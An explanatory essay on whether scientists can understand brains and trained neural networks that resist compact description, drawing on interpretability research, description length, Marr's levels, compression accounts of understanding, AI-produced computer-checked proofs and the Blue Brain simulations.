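# Can people understand systems too complex to describe to one another? Abstraction, detailed models and large learned systems

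## What it would mean to understand a system too large to describe

Scientists usually explain complicated things with short descriptions. A few equations cover the orbits of the planets, and a paragraph covers the tides. Brains and trained neural networks may have so many parts, shaped by so much learning, that no exact description is short enough for one person to hold in mind or pass on to another. In that case, some researchers want abstract theories that people can communicate, while others want detailed models first, and short theories later if the models yield any.

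Neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, show the puzzle most clearly. A neuroscientist who cannot explain a brain can blame missing measurements, but anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it and follow every step of its arithmetic. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people who can write the code for an image-recognising network in under 100 lines still cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

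### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 has a total of 6 − 4 = 2 and outputs 2. If the inputs were 1 and 4, the total would be −2 and the output 0. The network learns its weights in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, which are numbers the network computes internally while it processes a given input.

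A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from arbitrary values, measures how far the outputs fall short of a target, adjusts every weight a little to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For language models, the basic target is the next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a model predicts it. The program cuts the text into pieces ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Successive layers then revise each list based on the surrounding words, so that "bat" may lose its association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network gives a probability for every piece that could come next.

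A person who read one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about a thousand years to read a model with 32 billion weights, which is far from the largest in use. Even then, the weights would mean nothing to the reader, since no single weight concerns bats or baseball.

Researchers therefore look for larger units. A feature is a pattern of activations that they take to stand for one property of the input or of the planned output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons rising and falling together, or in the simplest case one neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that it should be the smallest such subset. One well-studied circuit detects that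 a sequence has occurred earlier in the text and continues it the same way. Calling something a feature or a circuit is a hypothesis about what it represents or does. Researchers test it with an intervention, in which they set an internal quantity to a chosen value and see what changes downstream.

People disagree about how far this will go. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. He offers this as a working hypothesis, with preliminary figures. If he is right, people could look up what most neurons do, but they would still want to know how the neurons together produce a particular answer.

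### Four things people call understanding

The word "understand" covers at least four abilities: predicting what a system will do, controlling it, explaining why it behaves as it does, and teaching any of this to someone else. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, even with something as simple as bread dough.

Someone who passes a bakery every day may notice that the loaves are flat on Mondays, and so can predict the bread without knowing how to improve it. The baker can control it. She moves a slow dough closer to the oven, adds less water when the flour feels damp, and gets much the same loaf all year. Bakers did this for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A microbiologist can explain why the dough rises: yeast feeds on its sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the stretchy gluten traps. But the same microbiologist may bake badly, and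 could not predict the height of tomorrow's loaf to the centimetre. A baker who judges dough by feel may never be able to teach her skill in words, while a printed recipe can give thousands of strangers a fair degree of control without explaining why the bread rises.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares present-day language models to steam engines, which people ran long before thermodynamics explained them. Developers can control the models to some extent by trying a change and watching the behaviour, but they often cannot say why a change worked.

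According to de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. Their test of intelligibility is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. The yeast explanation easily passes this test, because anyone who has grasped it can see that dough will rise slowly in a refrigerator.

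Computer models are often harder to understand. An astrophysicist can simulate a star and still not know which of the model's assumptions produced which part of the result. De Regt and colleagues hold that understanding the simulation means having insight into that connection, which running the program does not supply. They treat their test for intelligibility as sufficient but not necessary, and they hold that intelligibility depends on the skills and background of the people concerned. So the claim that nobody understands a system is always partly a claim about people's skills and background.

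### Description length

To say that a system is "too large to describe", we need a way to measure the size of a description. Computer scientists use description length, the number of bits needed to write a description in some fixed language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

A one-line program can produce the thousand-digit string 010101... by printing "01" five hundred times. But for nearly every string that records a thousand tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, no program appreciably shorter than the string can produce it, because the string has no pattern for a program to use. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, since switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator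 between the two languages.

The measure applies only to descriptions that allow exact reproduction, which is a strict requirement. "About half of the tosses came up heads" is short, true and often all that anyone needs to know, though no one could rebuild the record from it. A short, exact description can also give a person almost no ability to predict on its own. A few lines of code will print the digits of pi for as long as the computer runs, but someone who has memorized them still cannot name the millionth digit without doing the calculation.

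A trained network's weights, together with the program that runs it, are an exact description of the network. People disagree about whether a far shorter exact description exists and what they could do with it.

### Levels of description

An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail on purpose. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, define abstraction as replacing part of the universe with a model of similar but simpler structure. In their example from programming, a programmer who types "sort" gets the same ordered list of numbers whichever of many sorting procedures the computer uses.

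Abstractions differ in their level of description, meaning the kind of parts and quantities they refer to, such as molecules, neurons, algorithms or goals. The vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known account of levels in his book *Vision* (1982). He noted that physicists describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature, pressure and density, without an equation for each particle, and then try to show that this description agrees in principle with one at the level of particles. He proposed three levels for machines that process information and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

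Marr's top level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition matches what shoppers think is fair: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr held that these rules single out addition, although a register that rolled over to zero at 100 dollars would also obey all four. The middle level describes the algorithm and how the numbers are written. A register can use ordinary digits, add the rightmost column first and carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The bottom level describes the physical form, which in a register is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm in a very different physical form.

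A shopper who complains about a wrong bill could need an answer at any of these levels. If the register charges for returned goods, its makers got the rules of the bill wrong. If it adds 7 and 5 and gets 2, it is dropping the carry. If the display stays dark, the wiring may be at fault. Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The number of levels is not fixed. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four, and Levenstein and colleagues find no consensus in neuroscience on which levels matter or what defines one.

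As Keller and Eisenmann point out, all three levels look full for language models, because engineers know the chips and the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and they wrote the training objective themselves. Yet the models still do things that nobody predicted from this knowledge. Part of the trouble is that the multiplications follow the same pattern in every model of a given design, much as every electronic register runs on transistors, so knowing them does not show what procedure a particular set of weights carries out when the model solves, say, a school mathematics problem. The objective specifies what training rewarded, which does not determine what the trained network computes.

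### Two positions and three claims

One position holds that science must work with communicable theories, meaning theories short and simple enough for one person to pass to another, who can then use them. Its supporters argue that if nobody can hold a theory in mind, nobody can reason from it, spot its mistakes or apply it to a new case. If a system has no short exact description, every communicable theory will leave most of the system out. On this view, scientists must find the level of description at which the omissions do least harm, as physicists did with gases. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It sets individual activations aside and looks for a few large-scale variables that change in regular ways and help with interpretation, prediction and intervention.

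The opposing view is that detailed models must come first, because nobody knows in advance which details matter and an early abstraction may discard the ones that produce the behaviour. Levenstein and colleagues, who themselves defend abstraction, repeat an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Advocates of detailed simulation, which reproduces as many of a system's measured parts as possible in a computer, take the joke fairly seriously. They would build the full model, check it against measurements, and only then find out which details it can do without. They also value mechanistic models, which explain a behaviour by a system's parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. Unlike a summary of past behaviour, such a model can predict what will happen when someone alters a part, even under untested conditions.

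Both sides appeal to the thought that some systems lie beyond human understanding, and this thought runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that no short exact description of the system exists. This is a claim about the system, so it would hold for any reader, human or machine. If it is true of some network, no method can shrink that network without loss, and people have to settle for approximate accounts, which may still be very good.

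A more hopeful claim is that a short description exists but people cannot find it. The digits of pi, for example, look random to anyone who does not know where they came from. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so a long, failed search is weak evidence that no short description exists. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has voiced a related worry, quoted in Hyperdimensional, that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

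A description might also exist, and someone might even have it, but people might be unable to use it. It might contain hundreds of interlocking conditions, or it might resemble the program for pi, whose results appear only when a machine runs it. Whether people can use a description depends on human memory and reasoning, so experiments on people are relevant, and the answer may change with better diagrams, longer training or a division of labour among specialists. Lillicrap and Kording allow that some future AI may understand a trained network that no human can.

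Speakers seldom say which of these they mean. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what goes on inside neural networks. He hoped AI could be made to reach its answers by a process that breaks down into interpretable parts. This suggests he attributes the difficulty more to how people now build neural networks than to the limits of human understanding.

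## The argument that understanding must be short enough to pass on

Lillicrap and Kording turned their puzzle about cats and dogs into a general argument about what people can understand. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it.
2. Any system that matches human performance in a complicated world must contain a great deal of information about that world, and most of this information has no shorter form.
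3. Brains contain such information, and so do networks trained on hard tasks.
4. So nobody can hand another person a compact working model of a brain or of such a network.

In this argument, a working model is one that can do the task. A description of a trained network is useful only if it would let programmers write an equally good network by hand, without any training. Rough descriptions are still possible under this argument, such as a simplified account of eye movements that predicts roughly where a person will look.

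### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games of Go, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each. Advice that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. They add that the useful rules have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still lacks much of what would improve her game. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, without much success.

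The everyday world is even harder to describe briefly. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about each, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns carry them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so everyone has to learn them from experience. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even the shrunken networks. The argument does not cover every ability. Scientists have good compact models of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, because that task is simple.

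Balloons support the argument better than Go does, because it is much more plausible that balloons have no short description at all. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find perfect play by searching every possible game, given vastly more time than anyone has. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned only by playing against itself, not from data about a complicated world. Anyone who could rerun its training code exactly, with the same random choices, would get the same weights. So both perfect play and that particular network have short exact descriptions, but Go players still lack a short description they can use at the board.

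Lillicrap and Kording respond by dividing the description into two parts. The first is a set of compact principles: the network's architecture (how its units are arranged and connected), its training objective and its learning rule. Researchers can write these as a few equations and teach them to students. The second part is the data, which nobody can summarise. Someone who heard the contents and label of every photograph read out would still not grasp the whole collection.

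They recommend the same division for brains. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, about 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant or unrelated to brains. So the rules by which a brain grows and learns may be short enough to communicate even if its contents are not. Following this advice, researchers who map the brain's wiring would focus on its large-scale anatomy and recurring motifs, which genes probably specify, more than on the exact connections between individual neurons.

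Lillicrap and Kording treat these conclusions as tentative. They say compactness has been necessary for understanding "at least so far", and they accept that brains may be easier to describe than artificial networks, for instance if brains divide cleanly into modules. They are more sceptical of the comparison with a gas, because atoms are interchangeable and neurons may not be.

### Predicting without running the simulation

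Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed a test of whether a description is compact enough to count as understanding, and it does not require counting bits. Suppose neuroscientists had a model of a brain circuit that was accurate down to the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a neuron. If running this model were the only way to predict an animal's behaviour, Gao and Ganguli would not say that anyone understood how the circuit produced that behaviour.

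Gao and Ganguli's benchmark for understanding, which they take from the physicist Richard Feynman, is that people should be able to say something about the solutions to a theory's equations without solving them. De Regt and colleagues' test of intelligibility is much the same. The benchmark allows for partial understanding, since an engineer may know that fast water will swirl behind a bridge pier and still have to compute the details. Gao and Ganguli want neuroscientists to build a hierarchy of models, from detailed to very simple, that all predict the important aspects of behaviour at different resolutions. By moving between these models, researchers would learn which biological details matter for a given behaviour.

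Gao and Ganguli also applied the test to artificial networks, and judged that researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of them despite having every connection and the complete training history. Theorists could make some general statements without a simulation. For instance, they knew that training slows down mainly at saddle points, where the error has levelled off but can still fall further. That is useful for training networks, but it does not explain why a particular network classifies a particular picture as a cat.

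Gao and Ganguli also give a reason to be careful with short descriptions that seem to work. Experimenters who record from hundreds of neurons often find that a handful of shared patterns account for most of the activity. Gao and Ganguli derived an upper limit on the number of such patterns, which depends on how complex the animal's task is and how smoothly the activity varies across it. They report that recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions fit this account. Recording more neurons during the same simple task would not reveal more patterns. A simple description of a brain area may therefore mostly reflect the simplicity of the task.

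### Compression and its shadow

Neither paper explains why understanding should have to be short. The most direct answer, from *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019), is that understanding is a kind of compression. On Wilkenfeld's view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can use a representation to generate useful information about it from a shorter description.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think this is close but wrong. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by rewriting Brahe's records in shorthand. But only Kepler could predict where Venus would be next month, because he had found a pattern in the planets' motion rather than in the notation.

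Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of its structure that helps one predict it. This leads to compression, because people don't need to store separately what they can predict. They therefore call compression the shadow of understanding, an effect that other things can also produce. Wilkenfeld could reply that shorthand yields no new useful information about planets, so it doesn't count as understanding on his definition either. The two views would then agree about the stenographer, but Wilkenfeld's answer would depend mostly on what counts as "useful".

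Queloz and Beckmann make the link between prediction and compression precise with a standard formula. Write L for description length, D for the data and M for a model. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D|M) is the length of whatever one still has to record once the model is in hand. One of their examples is an hourly weather log. At one bit per hour, for rain or dry, the log takes 24 bits a day. Now suppose that a front arrives once a day and always brings six hours of rain. The observer needs to record only the starting hour, which takes 5 bits. If the rule itself takes 400 bits to write down, it pays for itself in about three weeks.

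A shorter theory can be worse to think with. Logicians have shown that a single connective, "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if". But the statement "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), where the arrow stands for "not both". Using only this connective makes almost everything people want to say longer. Queloz and Beckmann consider the reduction a real discovery about logic, but one that doesn't save effort in everyday reasoning.

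Queloz and Beckmann explain why people prize short theories mainly in social terms. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, and they can rarely watch a pilot or a doctor long enough to judge her skill. So they ask her to explain something or answer a what-if question. On this account, the concept of understanding developed as a quick proxy for robust competence, which holds up in unfamiliar conditions. An expert who wants to earn trust this way must show her understanding in a conversation, and a teacher has to fit hers into lessons. Both needs favour a few general principles. Limited memory also favours smaller models, but it would not by itself push people towards anything as neat as Kepler's laws.

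A system without these social needs can develop what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which combines strong predictive power with a complexity that nobody can communicate. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this category. If training rewards a network only for predicting well, nothing pushes it towards principles simple enough to teach.

This changes the first step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a compact description is a mark of the understanding people prize, but other kinds exist. A chess grandmaster may understand a position through a sense of it that she cannot put into words. The conclusion still holds, because she cannot pass that sense on to a beginner. But the social account is a conjecture about how a concept developed, and Queloz and Beckmann offer no experiment to support it. They also mention a rival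 reason for preferring simple models, which is that complicated ones are more likely to fit accidents in past data rather than real patterns. That reason would apply even to someone who never shared her theories.

### Knowing the recipe

One objection to Lillicrap and Kording's remedy is that someone can know the training code without knowing the trained network. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short self-archived reply, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) compare claiming to understand a network because one knows its training code to claiming to understand the brain because one can describe it with physics. Gao and Ganguli's observation about artificial networks also supports this objection.

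Lillicrap and Kording could accept much of this. They recommend studying the recipe because people who know how a network learns can build a variant for a new task, while the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs. But this is knowledge of how to make networks, and the learning rule will give little help to a doctor who asks why a network flagged a particular scan. Explanations based on training may do better for some behaviours of language models.

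Ierusalem and Senin also have a good argument against the idea that compactness makes code understandable. In their hypothetical example, a program of 10,000 lines creates a network with only 1,000 weights, yet people would understand the longer program better. A programmer who makes a mistake in the program can work out what else it will affect, while someone who makes a mistake in a network's design often cannot. This matches ordinary experience with software. Organisation seems to matter at least as much as length, and a long description in well-separated parts may be easier to use than a short, tangled one.

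### What a community can understand

The argument so far has been about one person describing a system to another. But scientists also have colleagues, notebooks and computers, and a community may understand a system that no single member understands.

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni explores this possibility by asking readers to suppose that neuroscientists know only 0.1 percent of what there is to know about the brain. If their knowledge grew by 3.5 percent a year, a rate he finds easy to believe, they would know all of it in 200 years. Yet he expects that even then every neuroscientist would deny understanding the brain, because no one could absorb all that knowledge, and that they would keep asking questions that had already been answered.

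Yarkoni thinks this is already happening. His main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Researchers know that activity there rises when people remember their own past, imagine their future or worry about the week ahead. Most would still say that nobody knows what the network does. Yarkoni replies that this list may be the answer, and that researchers look for a single core function because they want explanations that "fit inside our heads all at once".

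He draws a parallel with intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have spent a century looking for the single ability behind this. But if every test draws on many separate mechanisms that each tend to help, the scores will rise and fall together without any common cause. In that case the true explanation is a long list, and a researcher who insists on one short principle won't find one.

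The colleagues Yarkoni criticises can fairly answer that a list of when some regions become active does not explain why those regions are needed, or what would happen if they were damaged. Yarkoni grants that for many questions, such as how sleep works in the brain, even all present knowledge may not be enough. A demonstration would strengthen his claim. If scientists already hold the answer to some open question in scattered pieces, a patient group should be able to assemble the pieces and make predictions that surprise the specialists.

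Mathematics has a better-documented case in the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important family of algebraic structures. Many people worked on the proof over many years, and it runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as something "no human had fully understood". In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had translated the proof into a form a computer can check. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, so mathematicians who had relied on one another's work for decades had got almost all of it right.

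They could do this because proofs are easy to divide into parts. A mathematician can use a colleague's theorem without reading the proof, since the statement is usually short even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages. So a community still needs descriptions that its members can communicate at the points where one specialist's work meets another's. Whether brains and trained networks can be divided in a similar way is an open question, and Lillicrap and Kording's remark about modules suggests that they would think it important.

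### Proofs that nobody can survey

Until the 1970s, mathematicians had to follow a proof's reasoning to confirm it, so checking a proof and understanding it went together. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on a computer for part of the checking. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. A computer confirmed that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

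A student can follow this plan in a few minutes, but nobody could work through all the cases by hand. Some philosophers and mathematicians doubted whether the argument should count as a proof. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with proof-checking software. This work made people surer that the theorem was true, but it did not give them a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

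Artificial intelligence has since made this situation much more common. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. By their count, 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for frontier mathematics.

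OpenAI recognised that publishing proofs would not be enough, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Later that month, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London complained that the laboratories had flooded the field with papers that were almost impossible for people to understand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

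Checking a proof with Lean still requires some human understanding. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the problem people wanted solved. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this across the October results. This check is easiest when the statement is short. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition.

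The readable paper can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that one lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding code proves. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who read the paper may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

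The most extreme example came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all of it passed Lean's checker and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). James Maynard of Oxford was almost certain that the proof was correct, but hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and he said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

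Mathematicians immediately began looking for the explanation. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language, though it still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. By the end of the month, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reported that one team had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. That would still fill more than a thousand printed pages, but it is less than half a percent of the original. The first proof was evidently far longer than it had to be, and a trained network may likewise have a description far shorter than its size suggests.

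The comparison with networks has a limit, though. The Riemann hypothesis has a short, exact statement, so people knew what they wanted explained and could use a computer to check whether each shorter proof still worked. Nobody can state equally precisely what it is to recognise a cat, and the closest anyone has come is a very large collection of labelled photographs.

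## The argument for detailed models first, and what brain simulations have shown

Mathematicians had a complete proof of the four-colour theorem before they found a simpler one. Supporters of detailed brain models want neuroscientists to work in the same order, building a full model before looking for a simpler one.

People who favor building detailed models first argue mainly that nobody knows in advance which parts matter. The simplified neuron in most models adds up its weighted inputs, so it makes no difference where on the neuron an input arrives. In many real neurons the location matters, because two signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger combined effect than the same signals on separate branches. Someone who starts with the simplified neuron leaves this effect out, and can't learn from that model alone whether leaving it out was a mistake.

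An early abstraction can also become an assumption. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the simplified neuron represents only their rate, the number of spikes per second. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, note that experimenters also often average spikes across time, cells or repeated trials. If the exact timing of spikes mattered, averaging would erase it, and the recordings would seem to confirm that only rates matter. Cao and Yamins defend the use of rates, which predict much of what animals do in laboratories, but accept that behaviour in the wild may be considerably more complex.

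Detailed models also allow experiments that are impossible in animals. A researcher who destroys part of an animal's brain cannot put it back. In a simulation, she can remove one type of ion channel, run the model again from the same starting point, record every neuron, and then restore the channel and remove another. If removing a part makes no difference to the behaviour she is studying, she can leave it out of a simpler model.

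The neuroscientist Henry Markram based a large research project, the Blue Brain Project, on this plan. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, he proposed to the Swiss research authorities that people did not need to know everything about the brain before modelling it. The project began under his direction in 2005, with IBM as a partner. In a 2006 article about it, Markram argued that neuroscientists had gathered enough data over the past century to start assembling biologically accurate models.

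He thought known facts could fill many of the gaps in the data. For example, if researchers know the shapes of the neurons in a piece of cortex and how densely they are packed, they can calculate where the branches of two neurons come close enough to connect, which rules out many possible wirings. *A data-driven pipeline for digital reconstruction* (O'Reilly, Iavarone and colleagues, 2017), which Markram co-wrote, claimed that the project had turned sparse measurements into dense maps of circuits and used the maps to predict new experimental findings.

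Markram was much too optimistic about the pace. Around the time the European Commission awarded a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which he co-directed, he said its researchers could realistically simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain*. The project ended in 2023 without doing so, but the missed deadline doesn't settle whether detailed models should come first.

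### Which details an explanation needs

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about what a model must match to explain anything. Mechanists hold that biologists need a mechanistic model of a phenomenon to explain it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, lists useful models that fall short of this. Some only summarise data, some use vague terms to cover gaps, and some show how a phenomenon might happen but not how it actually does. Mechanists object most to a model that is only a single rule for turning inputs into outputs. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, reports their complaint that using such a model means treating the system as a black box and never looking "under the hood".

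In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver stated the mechanists' demand more exactly, in a passage that Cao and Yamins quote. They required the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the parts.

Even a famous model may not clearly meet this demand. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, which they had fitted to voltage changes in a squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations matched the data and suggested features of ion channels that nobody had yet seen. Craver denied that they amounted to a full mechanistic model, because terms such as "activation" stood for mechanisms that nobody had identified. The philosopher Arnon Levy replied that Hodgkin and Huxley had deliberately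 described the total flow of ions, much as geneticists describe the spread of a gene variant without following each animal. According to Cao and Yamins, everyone in the dispute agrees that the model is mechanistic once its variables stand for subunits of the ion channels. Here the compact equations came first and helped researchers look for the parts, the reverse of the order Markram recommends.

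Craver denies critics' charge that mechanists think more detail always makes a better explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports him as saying that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. He and Kaplan later argued that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" In their definition, which Cao and Yamins quote, the complete mechanism contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to that contrast, meaning the parts and activities of the mechanism that make the difference. An explanation of why a dough rose slowly rather than quickly includes how many yeast cells were alive and how fast they were producing gas, but not the position of every cell. The positions may matter if the question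 is why the loaf has a large hole on the left rather than an even crumb.

Sometimes the way a system's parts are connected explains most of its behavior. Levy and another philosopher, William Bechtel, argue that mechanists can then leave out what the parts are made of. Suppose part A switches on part B, and part C comes on only while A and B are both active. If B is slow to respond, a short burst of activity in A ends before B comes on, and C stays off. Only a long burst switches on C, whether the parts are genes or neurons. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further and argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation does not need maximum detail.

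Mechanists and defenders of abstraction agree that only relevant detail counts, but they have more trouble saying how a scientist should find out what is relevant. As a practical test, Cao and Yamins suggest that a model has kept enough detail if it runs, meaning that it produces the behaviour researchers want to explain when given new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram with one box for each area of the visual system fails, because nobody can feed it a photograph and get back the name of an object. Cao and Yamins recommend the least detailed description that still captures what matters for the behaviour and predicts it. Researchers may need a finer model to predict which pictures a monkey will get wrong than to predict only its average score.

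A model can also get the right answers by a method the brain doesn't use. Cao and Yamins ask whether the model's parts match the brain's parts as well as one animal's match another's. No two monkeys have identical neurons, but researchers can often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted mixture of neurons in another, say 0.7 times the activity of one cell plus 0.3 times that of a second. The same kind of mixture should link the model's units to a monkey's neurons, with predictions as accurate as those from another monkey. This test excludes some models that work well, such as a network with one enormous layer. Mathematicians have proved that such a network can approximate whatever a network with many layers computes, but no mixture that links two monkeys would turn several brain areas in a row into a single layer.

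### What simplification costs

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is less confident that a successful abstraction describes the brain as it is. Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, a summary of part of her book *The Brain Abstracted*, argues that anyone drawing philosophical conclusions from neuroscience has to remember how drastically scientists simplify the brain to study it, in their experiments as well as their models. For instance, they breed laboratory animals in which certain causes are easier to see than in wild ones, and so they come to understand something they have partly made.

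In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta calls her view haptic realism, after the sense of active touch. She holds that scientists learn about things by handling and reshaping them for practical ends such as medicine, and that they cannot remove their own contribution from the result. Simplification becomes a problem when people forget it and assume the brain is as their model describes it. New Books Network's *M. Chirimuuta, "The Brain Abstracted"* reports her conclusion that the standard simplifications mislead people about how the brain works, and contrasts the brain's low energy use with the massive data centres that run AI.

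Chirimuuta thinks that no model can represent a neural system in its entirety, so this is not necessarily an argument for detailed simulation. According to *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her book, she holds that rival frameworks rest on different simplifying assumptions and that none is intrinsically more realistic than the others. The first large Blue Brain model, for example, had detailed neurons but left out the glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Markram's supporters could reply that a model with ion channels is still more realistic about ion channels, which is what a researcher needs to know how a drug that blocks them will act.

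Cao and Yamins also treat their abstractions as provisional, but they expect failed predictions to expose the bad ones. Chirimuuta's argument suggests that this may not always happen, because if scientists simplify the experiment in the same way as the model, the predictions may succeed without revealing anything about what both leave out.

### A piece of rat cortex

In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a reconstruction of a small piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in an area that handles touch. According to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, it contained 31,346 neurons of 55 types, classified by shape. The wiring came from an algorithm, not from tracing the connections in a real rat. The algorithm found places where the branches of two neurons touched, then applied further biological constraints, such as the usual number of synapses between connected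 neurons. It produced about 8 million connections, in one of many arrangements that would fit the data.

In the model, neurons fired together in waves or irregularly, depending on the calcium level in the simulated fluid around them. The team also reported that the model reproduced the results of several earlier experiments without being adjusted to fit them.

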